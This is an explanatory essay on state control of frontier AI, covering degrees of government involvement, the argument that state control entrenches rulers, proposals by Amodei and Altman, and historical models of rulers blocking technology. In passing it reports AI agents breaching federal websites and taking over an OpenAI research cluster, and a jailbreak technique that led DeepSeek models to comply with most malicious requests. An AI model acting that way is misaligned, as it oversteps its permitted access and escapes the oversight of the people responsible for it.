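# Governments and advanced AI: state control, its historical record, and the argument that states entrench existing power

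## What government involvement means and what the entrenchment argument claims

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In the United States, private companies build these systems, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The government can involve itself by buying the systems, paying for research, testing models before release or, in the most extreme case, taking over the companies. People who want a larger role for the state usually point to dangers that a company cannot manage alone, such as large-scale cyberattacks or new biological weapons. Critics answer that governments have their own interests, and that control over the most capable AI would help the people in office stay there. This is the entrenchment argument, where entrenchment means a change that makes those who already hold power harder to remove or restrain.

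Much of the dispute concerns the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and uses to produce answers. Anyone with the file of weights and enough computing power can run the model, copy it or train it further, and further training can remove restrictions the developer built in. Someone who uses the model through the developer's online service can do only what the developer permits, and the developer can end the service.

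### Degrees of involvement

Nationalisation is the transfer of ownership of a company or its assets to the state. *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024) describes options between full nationalisation and leaving companies alone, which debate about AI often overlooks. The paper is partly a response to Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast of a single government-run AI project. Cheng and Katzke use "soft nationalisation" to mean state control of a company through contracts, orders, licences or shareholdings, without full ownership. They list thirteen groups of policy levers, each ranging from mild to intrusive. Oversight, for example, ranges from access to monitoring data, through inspections, to officials stationed permanently inside the company. They expected the US government to use more of these levers as its security concerns grew, and to take full ownership only as a last resort.

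The table sorts the possibilities into eight degrees, in rough order of control.

| Degree | What the government can do | Who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Use a model on terms agreed with the seller | The company, though a copy may run on a government network |
| Funder | Steer research with money or computing time | The company or institution that does the research |
| Tester | Examine a model, often before release | The company |
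| Licensor | Refuse permission to train or release a model | The company |
| Shareholder | Share in profits, and vote if its shares carry votes | The company |
| Issuer of binding orders | Require or forbid particular acts | The company, subject to the orders |
| Owner | Appoint managers and set policy | The state, through the company |
| Builder | Decide what to train and who may use it | The state, from the start |

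The US government already occupies several of these positions. It is a customer of OpenAI, which agreed in February 2026 to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified network, according to Dubach's *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*. It also funds the Genesis Mission, a Trump administration programme for AI in science. The expected federal contribution is $100 million, while OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker AMD are putting in more than $1 billion, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT.

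The US government's testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. A 2026 executive order invites developers to give the government access to new models for 30 days before release. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) describes this scheme as voluntary and notes that the order rejects licensing. The Chinese government is closer to a licensor, since it requires developers to file and register their models.

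A government can take shares in a company, as the United States did with the chip maker Intel. Under a 2025 agreement, it invested $8.9 billion for about 9.9 per cent of Intel's common stock and received no board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. When asked in September 2026 why the government did not take shares in the leading AI companies too, President Trump said he might, as Stan (2026) reports in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. He ruled out nationalising them in the same interview.

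In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to require developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Developers had to disclose their training plans and safety test results, but Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that the order did not require them to run any particular test. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His administration has since gone further in at least one case, by temporarily restricting access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

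The examples used for state ownership and development of AI come from other fields. Cheng and Katzke cite Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage finance companies that the government took control of in the 2008 financial crisis, as the precedent for government control of boards and executive appointments. The usual model for a state that builds the technology itself is the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a similar programme to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive work.

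The table's order is approximate. A tenth of Intel's shares without a board seat gives the government less say over the company than a licensing power would, and a very large customer can put more pressure on a company than a small shareholder can. The last column changes more sharply. In the first six of the eight degrees, the company keeps the weights, so a government that wants to use a model against the company's wishes has to persuade, pay or compel it. A government that owns the company or builds the model itself can use the model without getting anyone else's agreement.

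A government that owns nothing can get round this by using open-weight models, which some developers publish for anyone to download. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that these models suit a state better than a supplier's service. A supplier can change its usage policy or go bankrupt, but nobody can take back a file the government already has. The argument holds only if the published models are good enough for the task.

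### The entrenchment argument

Stated as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows.

1. Frontier AI confers great power on whoever controls it.
2. States can take control of it.
3. The people who run states want to keep their power.
4. The usual checks (elections, legislatures, courts, a free press, rival companies) will not stop them from using frontier AI to do so.
5. Therefore state control of frontier AI tends to entrench the people who run the state.

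All four premises are empirical, but some are more disputed than others. Few people contest premise 3 as a general tendency, while the dispute over premise 4 is far from settled. Premises 1 and 2 fall in between, because most participants accept some version of them but disagree about how strong a version the facts support.

**Premise 1** rests partly on what AI has already done and partly on forecasts. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of what the model could do in offensive cyber operations, and the Cairo Review essay cites reports from June 2026 that the National Security Agency was using it to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. States value that kind of power, but it is still some way from the power over their own citizens or political rivals that entrenchment requires. Forecasts go much further. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, wrote in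 November 2026 that systems capable of overthrowing governments might arrive within a year if trends continued, but added that they might not. Someone who expects such systems soon will find the argument far more pressing than someone who expects AI to remain one useful tool among others.

**Premise 2** raises a legal question and a practical one. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act allows the executive to compel companies to accept defence contracts and to control the distribution of materials and services. Read literally, this could let a government project take so much of the available computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, even without a change of ownership. People disagree about whether the courts or Congress would accept that reading. Past uses of the Act have mostly redirected physical goods, such as medical supplies during the COVID-19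 pandemic. The blogger jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, thinks AI companies fit that pattern better than people assume, since they now control land, grid capacity, gas turbines and large amounts of computing hardware. A formal takeover would also raise questions of compensation, intellectual property and constitutional law, which would probably take a long time to settle, according to the Cairo Review essay.

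A state that seized a frontier AI developer might not be able to keep it at the frontier. China's government has much stronger means of coercion than Washington, but according to the same essay it probably would not gain from using them fully, because a nationalised company might lose its best researchers and fall behind. The seized model weights would still work, but they would become outdated as competitors trained better models. The state might therefore gain a great deal of power for only a short time, which could be enough for a government facing an election but of little use to one planning for decades.

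Readers of Cheng and Katzke's essay disputed how far legal and economic obstacles would hold a government back. One objected that a state that really believed in superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would find a way past them. A co-author replied that a government could direct the uses of AI that bear on national security while owning little or nothing, and that it was unclear what ownership would add. This implies that states can satisfy premise 2 of the entrenchment argument by less visible means than nationalisation.

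Premise 3 describes an incentive, which does not determine what a particular leader does. CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) contrasts Trump's effort to overturn the 2020 election with his apparent acceptance of the result when his party lost both houses of Congress in November 2026. The argument requires only that enough rulers try to hold on to office over the lifetime of a technology that stays in state hands after any one of them leaves.

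The argument depends mostly on **Premise 4**, and the 2026 midterm elections give evidence on both sides. Voters removed the president's party from control of Congress, so the electoral check worked, but its effect on AI policy is less certain. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the incoming House and 56 in the Senate, against the 290 and 67 votes needed to override a presidential veto. He still sees openings in bipartisan measures and must-pass bills. By December the incoming majority was arguing that the pace of AI development demanded action, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026).

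Trump has rejected AI regulation and named the Justice Department and the FBI as the "guardrail" against misconduct by AI companies, Anews reports in *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks* (2026). The two agencies may restrain companies well enough, but relying on them does little to restrain the executive branch, because they are part of it and it chooses whom to investigate.

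Even if all four premises are true, they establish only a tendency toward entrenchment, and its strength depends on how involved the government is. A government that has 30 days to test a model learns about it and may gain some influence over its release, while a government that builds a model gains the model itself. Evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

### Incompetence, capture and misuse

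People who distrust the state with AI often combine three different complaints. One is that the state is incompetent. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute (2026) makes a version of this complaint in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that markets discover which ideas work through constant trial, and that government ownership would put officials in charge of choosing firms and technical solutions. On this view, state control would probably lead to slower progress and worse products. Thierer also fears for speech and freedom, which is a separate concern.

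Another complaint is regulatory capture, in which firms steer their regulator to their own advantage. Financial ties make this somewhat plausible. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake...* (Moon, 2026) describes a July 2026 Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating the idea that leading AI companies should each give the United States 5 per cent of their equity. A government that holds such shares loses money whenever its regulators hold back a profitable model, which gives it a motive for leniency, but proving capture would require evidence that this motive changed a decision.

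The complaint closest to the entrenchment argument is overseer misuse, in which a public body uses its oversight powers or privileged access for ends other than public protection. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over the military use of the company's models. In *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Duffy called the declaration "a power play aimed at destroying the company". If she is right, the fault was misuse of power rather than a lack of skill or deference to industry.

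The same policy can attract several of these complaints at once. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) reports that free-market critics accuse the Trump administration of "picking winners and losers" through its market interventions, while other opponents see a slide toward authoritarianism. But one complaint can weaken another. A state too clumsy to run a frontier AI project would have trouble using one to hold on to power, so strong evidence of incompetence weakens premise 2. Both complaints can still be true of different tasks, since a government may be bad at training models but able to watch its opponents with models that others trained. The remedies also conflict. Giving a regulator more money, secrecy and distance from industry makes it harder for firms to capture, but also more dangerous if the people who control it misuse it.

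### The alternatives to state control

These complaints have to be weighed against the alternative to state control, which is probably control by the companies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that the country cannot leave it in the hands of oligarchs. Each complaint against the state has a counterpart for companies. Companies also fail at control. Trump's September interview touched on reports that OpenAI's AI agents had breached federal government websites. Without a regulator, companies can escape oversight without having to capture one. Executives have the same reasons as politicians to hold on to a powerful position, and the public cannot vote them out. But a company cannot arrest its critics or command an army, and it faces competitors and courts. Whether state or company control is more dangerous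 depends on how far AI makes those differences matter less.

Companies may also lack exclusive control of their models. Hastings-Woodhouse cites research by RAND, an American policy institute, which found that companies may be unable to protect their model weights from well-resourced states without government help. Wiblin thinks it "entirely possible" that China's government is already stealing weights from American companies, which would give it fuller access to frontier models than the US government has. If so, keeping the US government at a distance leaves the models open to China's government.

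Wide distribution is the other main alternative. Thierer favours decentralised experimentation, with broad taxes and generally applicable rules in place of public ownership. Publishing a model's weights takes the idea furthest, because no government or company can then cut off everyone else's access. It also means that nobody can withdraw the model from a criminal group or a hostile army. Users would still be unequal, because a large state or company can afford to run far more copies of the model than a newspaper or an opposition party can.

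## The case for government as overseer of frontier AI

Many people who want state involvement in AI ask only for an overseer, a public body with authority to examine, permit, restrict or stop developers' work. Some of their reasons support only inspection, while others, taken to their logical conclusion, support public ownership.

### Arguments for oversight

When a company sells access to a model, the people who would suffer from a cyberattack or an engineered virus take no part in the sale. The buyer and seller don't have to count those people's losses, so they will accept more danger than the public would. Economists call such losses externalities, and governments usually cite them when they regulate dangerous products. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared frontier models with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people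 if badly designed (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous' AI systems*). In cybersecurity the dangerous capability already exists. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reports that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

One objection to regulation is that courts could deal with these losses by making developers pay for the harm they cause. Developers would then have a reason to take care, and they know their own models better than any official does. This objection is strong for harms of ordinary size but weaker for a disaster that costs more than the developer is worth, because the company cannot pay the excess and so has little financial reason to prevent it. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and would not let a company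 escape liability by showing that it had followed the rules. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability alone is not enough.

The risk of theft by foreign states gives a government a more direct interest in oversight. If a developer's model weights are stolen, the company loses a commercial lead, but its country may lose a military one, so the company will probably spend less on security than the country would want. An overseer could make good security a condition of further training. Wiblin suggests that Congress could legislate for this, since nobody there is content with current security. The companies also seem to think their security could be better. According to the Greek technology site Infocom, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, partly to protect its weights better.

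But oversight can also make theft easier. Every inspector who can access a model's weights, and every government network that holds a copy, gives spies another way to steal them. This risk is a good reason not to let an overseer collect copies, but a much weaker reason to stop it from setting security standards and checking compliance on the company's premises.

A government can also bind all competitors at once. Two developers might each prefer to slow down if the other did too. But a developer that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rival, and the dangerous system arrives almost as soon, so both keep going. The companies describe their own position similarly. In The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises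 AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 at what it called a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

US rules do not bind developers in China, and President Trump has cited the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter rules. Amodei proposes slowing China as well, by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and cutting off remote access to data centres. The success of this approach depends on how well those controls are enforced. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China through a company called Megaspeed.

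The argument from legitimacy is that governments should make decisions about frontier AI because, unlike AI companies, they answer to voters, and courts can review their decisions. This accountability matters most for questions that no technical test can settle. For example, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. On this argument, that decision should not be left to one company's board.

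Elections and courts give a government only limited authority over particular decisions about AI. An election covers hundreds of issues and seldom produces a clear instruction on any of them. Courts act only when someone sues, and people cannot easily sue over a decision they have not heard about. Legislation is also slow, often for good reasons. Amodei warned in June that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to a "country of geniuses" in the several years Congress can take to act. In the meantime the executive decides, often under old laws not written for AI. The argument from legitimacy therefore supports an overseer working under a recent statute much more strongly than presidential discretion.

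The last argument starts from the German sociologist Max Weber's 1919 definition of the state as the community that successfully claims the monopoly of legitimate physical force within a territory. If a frontier model can disable a power grid or help to make a biological weapon, the company that controls it has something close to a private arsenal, and few governments would tolerate that. But this argument is hard to limit to oversight, because a state that must not leave such a weapon in private hands would seem to need to own it. Ownership would add frontier AI to the army and police that the same officials already command, so this argument supports the fear of entrenchment more than the other arguments for a larger state role do.

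### Aschenbrenner's forecast of a state project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took the argument from force to its conclusion in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in 2024. He expected huge growth in investment, computing power and algorithmic efficiency to produce AGI within a few years. He reasoned that AGI would be essential to military competition, so its secrets would become the most important defence secrets the United States had, and the government would take over the work to protect them. He forecast that by "late 26/27/28" the core research team of a few hundred people would move to a secure location while a trillion-dollar computing cluster was built at record speed. He called this "The Project" and presented it mainly as a prediction, which would come true "whether we like it or not".

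By early December 2026 no such project existed. The leading American developers were still private competitors, and Anthropic had just sold shares to the public in the largest stock market flotation in history, according to The Business Times. Trump had ruled out nationalising them. The milder part of the forecast has been more accurate, since the Pentagon now runs OpenAI's models on classified networks and the administration has restricted access to an Anthropic model. Hashim and colleagues say the administration's current approach amounts to licensing. Aschenbrenner's range runs to the end of 2028, so the forecast could still come true, but a government project would now have to absorb much larger companies than in 2024.

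His critics reply that such a project was never inevitable. Electricity, steel, explosives and computing all became essential to military power, but private firms developed and supplied most of them, with the government as a customer and often not the largest one. States could allow this because the secrets lay in the last few steps of building a weapon. A foreign state with electricity and jet engines still cannot build a B-2 bomber without the particular engineers and blueprints. Nuclear weapons are unusual in how much of their supply chain the government oversees. If AI resembles electricity, the state can buy models on the open market and keep secret only the data and software it adds to them.

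The disagreement is largely about how much must be added to a model before it becomes a weapon. The critics could cite Aschenbrenner's own figures from 2024, though these are less convincing now. GPT-4 alone solved about 2 per cent of the problems in SWE-Bench, a test of real programming work, while a product that added software for planning and using tools to a model solved 14 to 23 per cent. A model that can find thousands of serious vulnerabilities is much closer to a finished weapon than those systems were, at least in cyber operations. AI also differs from steel because a thief who copies the weights has the whole product. And training a frontier model requires an enormous cluster of scarce chips, which gives the state a bottleneck to control, as uranium enrichment did for nuclear weapons.

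Even so, the comparison with electricity shows that military importance alone does not lead to state ownership. It does not settle whether ownership would be desirable, or rule out a late and hurried takeover after some alarming event. By then, several developers might already have similar systems, in which case seizing one would achieve little.

### For and against public ownership

Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, thinks the state should take over the AI companies without paying their owners. Many readers took his first article on the subject as a call for a bailout, partly because France had paid industry large sums when it nationalised companies in the 1980s. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) rejects that model. Ackerman calls control of AI a "sovereignty question" and proposes using the Defense Production Act as the legal basis for a takeover. He distrusts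 the people running the companies and cites the OpenAI board, which said Altman was "not consistently candid" when it briefly dismissed him. He also points out that senior researchers keep building systems they think might kill everyone.

His sharpest example is a draft bill that Anthropic has promoted. As he reads it, a regulator could block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing about $1 billion of damage. He treats these figures as permission to do anything less. That is unfair, because the threshold only limits when a regulator can block a model, and people could still sue over smaller harms. But he has a point in objecting that a company helped write the rule for when the state may stop it.

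Confiscation without payment would conflict with the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. Ackerman also complains that the AI industry is embedding itself in the security state, yet nationalisation would give the security state the models outright. He hopes that a revived American left would be in charge, but a later government with other aims would inherit whatever the state had seized.

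In an R Street Institute essay, Adam Thierer opposes both full state ownership and soft nationalisation, which he says includes profit-sharing partnerships. He groups Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a 50 per cent public stake in large AI companies with the smaller stakes that Trump administration officials have reportedly discussed. He argues that all such plans rest on the belief that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He adds that every major technological revolution has produced similar demands, and he sees the history of state control over communications technology as a warning.

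Thierer makes a strong case against government shareholdings that require officials to choose which firms to support. His historical argument is weaker, because people could have been wrong to demand government control of the telephone or the internet and still be right to demand it for a technology that helps people make biological weapons. He also accepts generally applicable rules, which could include mandatory safety testing for every developer above a certain size, so much of his argument against government control does not weaken the case for government oversight.

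### What Amodei and Altman proposed

On 30 November 2026, the heads of the two best-known American developers published proposals within hours of each other. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law based on five principles. The table compares these principles with what Anthropic was doing voluntarily, using details from Infocom and Zvi.

| Principle | What the law would require | Anthropic's own practice |
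|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Reports on models that a developer trains or uses internally, as well as those it releases | Has begun to assess internal training and use |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or licensed third parties | Tests its models before release, as other major developers do |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts inside the company with access like an employee's | Has begun working with such evaluators |
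| Speed limits on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a more capable new model helps to build its successors | Plans to try a wait of 14 days |
| Pacing the frontier | Power to block training or use when capabilities pass set limits and safeguards have not kept up | Delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks |

The fourth principle addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. If each generation arrives faster than the last, people may have no time to find faults in one model before it helps build the next. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would give them some time, but it will help only if testers can find the important faults in that period.

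Amodei also wants US states to remain free to pass stricter laws than the federal one. He welcomed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement between the administration and leading AI companies, but argued that even one company backing out of its promises could endanger the public. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian countries might build powerful AI first.

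Critics of Amodei's plan disagree about what is wrong with it. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) describes it as a request that the government impose his own rules on every frontier company, and reports that it was poorly received outside Anthropic. Representative Greg Casar finds it too weak. He and Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough...* (2026). Zvi supports the principles but doubts that they would constrain companies. He does not see how a law could define a risk report that a determined company could not game, and he thinks companies have already given embedded evaluators less access than promised because they have trade secrets to protect.

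It is reasonable to suspect that Anthropic wants rules that suit Anthropic, especially now that it has public shareholders. The waiting period is some evidence against this, because the law Amodei proposes would make the company wait at least four times as long as it plans to wait voluntarily. But Anthropic has already begun embedding evaluators, so requiring them by law would mainly burden rivals that have not.

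Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, make a more general proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limiting how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, with limits that could rise as safety measures improve and human abilities grow. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system (one that reliably does what people intend) might act in ways too far beyond human understanding for anyone to control. They also want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

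OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, together with other tests. A developer can calculate perplexity during training with little extra computation. But scores depend on which text the tester chooses and how the model divides it into pieces, so a regulator would have to standardize both before comparing companies. A perplexity limit would also miss a model that gains dangerous abilities in later training or from better tools. The proposal is for shared industry standards, so it leaves open who would enforce them. If the state enforced them, someone would still have to decide whether the limit applied to the state's own models.

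### Whether governments can do the job

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the two government testing bodies with the longest records, have both found faults that developers missed. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined them could have taken control of the session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI had given the institute unusual access, including versions of its models with some protections removed.

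CAISI has also published results unfavourable to a developer. In the same month, it reported that the most secure model it tested from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards. The American models it tested for comparison complied with 8 per cent. CAISI is an American agency and has an interest in a result that favours American models, but others can repeat the test because DeepSeek publishes its weights.

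These cases are good evidence that public bodies can employ people who understand frontier models, but weaker evidence that they could control developers, because the access was voluntary and OpenAI wanted to fix the faults. The European Union's AI Office has firmer legal powers. Under the AI Act, it can demand information, evaluate general-purpose models and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It needs enough skilled staff to use those powers, and the companies it oversees can pay far higher salaries.

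Legal authority may achieve very little without the capacity to use it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would require a CAISI evaluation before a model's release. CAISI could not block the release, though, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI had too few staff to keep up, models could therefore be released before their evaluations were finished. Wiblin lists proper funding for CAISI as the most obvious addition to a spending bill that the president could not easily veto.

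Private auditors could do some of the work, and the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. That saves the government from recruiting assessors, but a company that picks and pays its own auditor will be tempted to pick a lenient one. Anthropic's June framework would counter this with a system for rating and assigning evaluators, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government assessment might be faster than building a private auditing industry from nothing, because there are only about five frontier developers to cover.

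Speed is a problem in the bills before Congress too. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of three recent proposals, because it would place government evaluators inside companies and let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the Act's other measures would take effect only after 18 months, during which several generations of models could appear.

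An overseer also has to know what has happened, and governments have sometimes found out late. The Australian government was slow to learn of the June 2026 breach of the online portal for Medicare, its public health insurance. A government that finds out late about intrusions into its own systems is unlikely to find out sooner about those at a private company. Wiblin suggests that Congress ask developers under oath, among other things, which models they are training now and what really happened when a swarm of AI agents took over an OpenAI research cluster. A tester that sees only the models a company submits would not learn the answers. Anthropic's June framework would require companies to report serious security incidents within 15 days, which would help with incidents they have noticed.

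### Public support and public trust

Americans strongly favour safety rules for AI. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, want the government to keep such rules even if they slow development. Respondents were asked to consider slower development, so their support goes beyond general approval of safety. In the same discussion, he reports that 67 per cent think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly.

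Far fewer people trust the government to regulate AI well than want AI regulated. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 44 per cent of American adults had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 47 per cent had little or none. Many people must therefore want the government to make rules that they do not expect it to write or enforce well. They may trust the companies even less. Support for regulation does not show how much discretion the public would give the regulator, so a politician who cites the 80 per cent as a mandate for broad executive powers is overstating the result.

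## Why rulers favour technology that protects their position

The entrenchment argument assumes that the people who run states want to keep their power. We can't predict from this alone which technologies they will adopt, because a ruler who wants to stay in office might also want a richer country with more to tax. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) examines why some nineteenth-century governments accepted factories and railways while others tried to keep them out.

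### The political replacement effect

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that rulers tend to block a useful innovation when it raises their chance of losing power, which they call the political replacement effect. An innovation can enrich a rival group, as industry enriched factory owners, who could then use their money to gain political influence. It can also change where opposition comes from. A ruler who knows which provinces are rebellious can station the army there, but after an economic upheaval the next revolt might start anywhere, so the ruler has to spread the same troops across the whole country.

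In this theory, losing income matters much less to a ruler than losing office. A ruler who is sure of staying can tax the gains from a new technology to recover any lost income, but one who loses office can't. The winners could promise to compensate a ruler who lost office, but the ruler knows they would have no reason to pay afterwards, which economists call a commitment problem. Acemoglu and Robinson give the example of British landowners, who kept their political power and so supported industrialisation even though it hurt land values.

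In the formal model, an innovation multiplies the country's output by α, so α = 1.05 means a gain of 5 per cent. The number μ measures the ruler's advantage over challengers, and γ measures how many times larger that advantage is if the ruler leaves things as they are. The ruler survives with probability ½ + μ after innovating and ½ + γμ − (α − 1) after blocking. The model subtracts α − 1 because citizens who miss out on a useful technology have more reason to want someone else in charge. The ruler innovates when

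α(½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (α − 1),

where each survival probability stays between 0 and 1. The table uses illustrative values of α = 1.05 and γ = 2.

| Ruler's advantage (μ) | Survival after innovating | Survival after blocking | Ruler's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | Innovate |
| 0.2 | 70% | 85% | Block |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | Innovate |

A ruler who is easily replaced adopts new technology because citizens would otherwise turn to a challenger who would. A ruler nobody can remove also adopts it, because they can tax the extra output. A ruler between these extremes is strong enough to block the technology and has reason to fear it.

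Acemoglu and Robinson also find that rulers are more likely to block a new technology when holding office brings them a large income that the technology would not increase, such as rents from land worked by serfs. They are less likely to block it when the workforce is well educated, because industry then produces larger gains. But education may also help people organise against the government, so fear of losing power can also lead a ruler to neglect schools.

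### A simplified rule

In a simplified version of this theory, a ruler prefers the option with the larger value of p(R + V), where p is the chance of keeping power, R is present revenue and V is the value of future rule. A ruler who loses power gets nothing. Suppose V is 400, in the same arbitrary units as revenue.

| Option | p | R | p(R + V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0.90 | 100 | 450 |
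| Productive but destabilising technology | 0.80 | 130 | 424 |
| Barely productive but stabilising technology | 0.95 | 105 | 480 |

The ruler adopts the stabilising technology, which raises revenue by only 5 per cent, and blocks the destabilising one, which would raise it by 30 per cent. The ruler would prefer the destabilising technology to the status quo only if it brought in at least 162.5.

The result depends heavily on V. If V is zero, perhaps because the ruler is about to retire, the three values become 90, 104 and about 100, and the productive technology has the highest value. The ruler is indifferent between the productive technology and the status quo when V is 140. A country can therefore weaken the motive for blocking by making office less valuable to the ruler.

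In Acemoglu and Robinson's 2006 model, an innovation can help a ruler only by making citizens richer. The entrenchment argument also needs stabilising technology, which helps a ruler by making them harder to remove. The same reasoning about incentives implies that rulers would favour such technology. But most of the history that Acemoglu and Robinson collected concerns rulers who blocked technology, so it is less direct evidence about rulers who adopted it to protect themselves.

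### Foreign threats and the historical evidence

Now suppose that a stronger neighbour threatens to invade, which cuts the ruler's chance of surviving under the status quo to 0.75. The status quo is then worth only 375. The productive technology is worth 424 if it makes the country strong enough to keep p at 0.80, so in that case the ruler adopts it. A stabilising technology such as a surveillance system may do little against an invading army. If the threat reduced the ruler's chance of surviving with that technology in the same proportion as under the status quo, to about 0.79, its value would fall to about 400, and the ruler would still choose the productive technology.

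Russia and Japan both changed course after foreign shocks. Russia built only one railway line under Nicholas I, who ruled from 1825 to 1855, according to Acemoglu and Robinson. His government feared that factories would concentrate discontented workers in the cities and that railways would let them travel. After Russia lost the Crimean War, his successor, Alexander II, freed the serfs and started a large railway programme. Japan's rulers began to industrialise rapidly after an American fleet arrived in Tokyo Bay in 1853. At the same time, they strengthened the central government and left much of the new industry to a few families close to it, so Japan is the closest of these cases to the stabilising technology in the table.

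The Habsburg emperor Francis I refused a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". Such policies probably did much to hold back economic growth, though other causes also contributed. On an index where Britain's industrial output per person in 1900 is 100, Russia rose only from 6 in 1800 to 8 in 1860, while Britain rose from 16 to 64.

Acemoglu and Robinson call their reading of this history "necessarily speculative". They do not measure how secure rulers were separately from what those rulers did. They treat American politicians as exposed and British aristocrats as secure, and their model predicts industrialisation in both countries. Someone who already knows that a country industrialised can usually find a reason to classify its rulers as one or the other. The Crimean War is also ambiguous, because defeat both left Russia vulnerable to foreign powers and weakened the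 tsar at home. The officials' stated fears are better evidence of motive. Later cases often lack such clear statements. One example is the Soviet Union's failure to build a national computer network, which might have had more to do with rivalry between ministries.

President Trump has cited Chinese competition to argue for lighter AI rules, which fits the prediction about foreign threats. But a president who cared only about economic growth might make the same argument, so it is weak evidence about his motives.

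### The supporters a ruler needs

Rulers depend on particular people, whereas the replacement model has a single ruler facing a mass of citizens. Selectorate theory describes this dependence using the sizes of two groups. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues define the selectorate (S) as the people with an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition (W) as the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a simple two-candidate election, S is the electorate and W is just over half of those who vote. In a military dictatorship, W may be a few dozen officers.

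Suppose a ruler has $1 million to spend on keeping the winning coalition loyal. If the coalition's size, W, is 50, each member can receive $20,000. If W is 500,000, each can receive only $2, and the ruler would do better to spend the money on something they all use, such as roads or clean water. The theory therefore predicts that leaders with large winning coalitions will put more effort into effective public policy.

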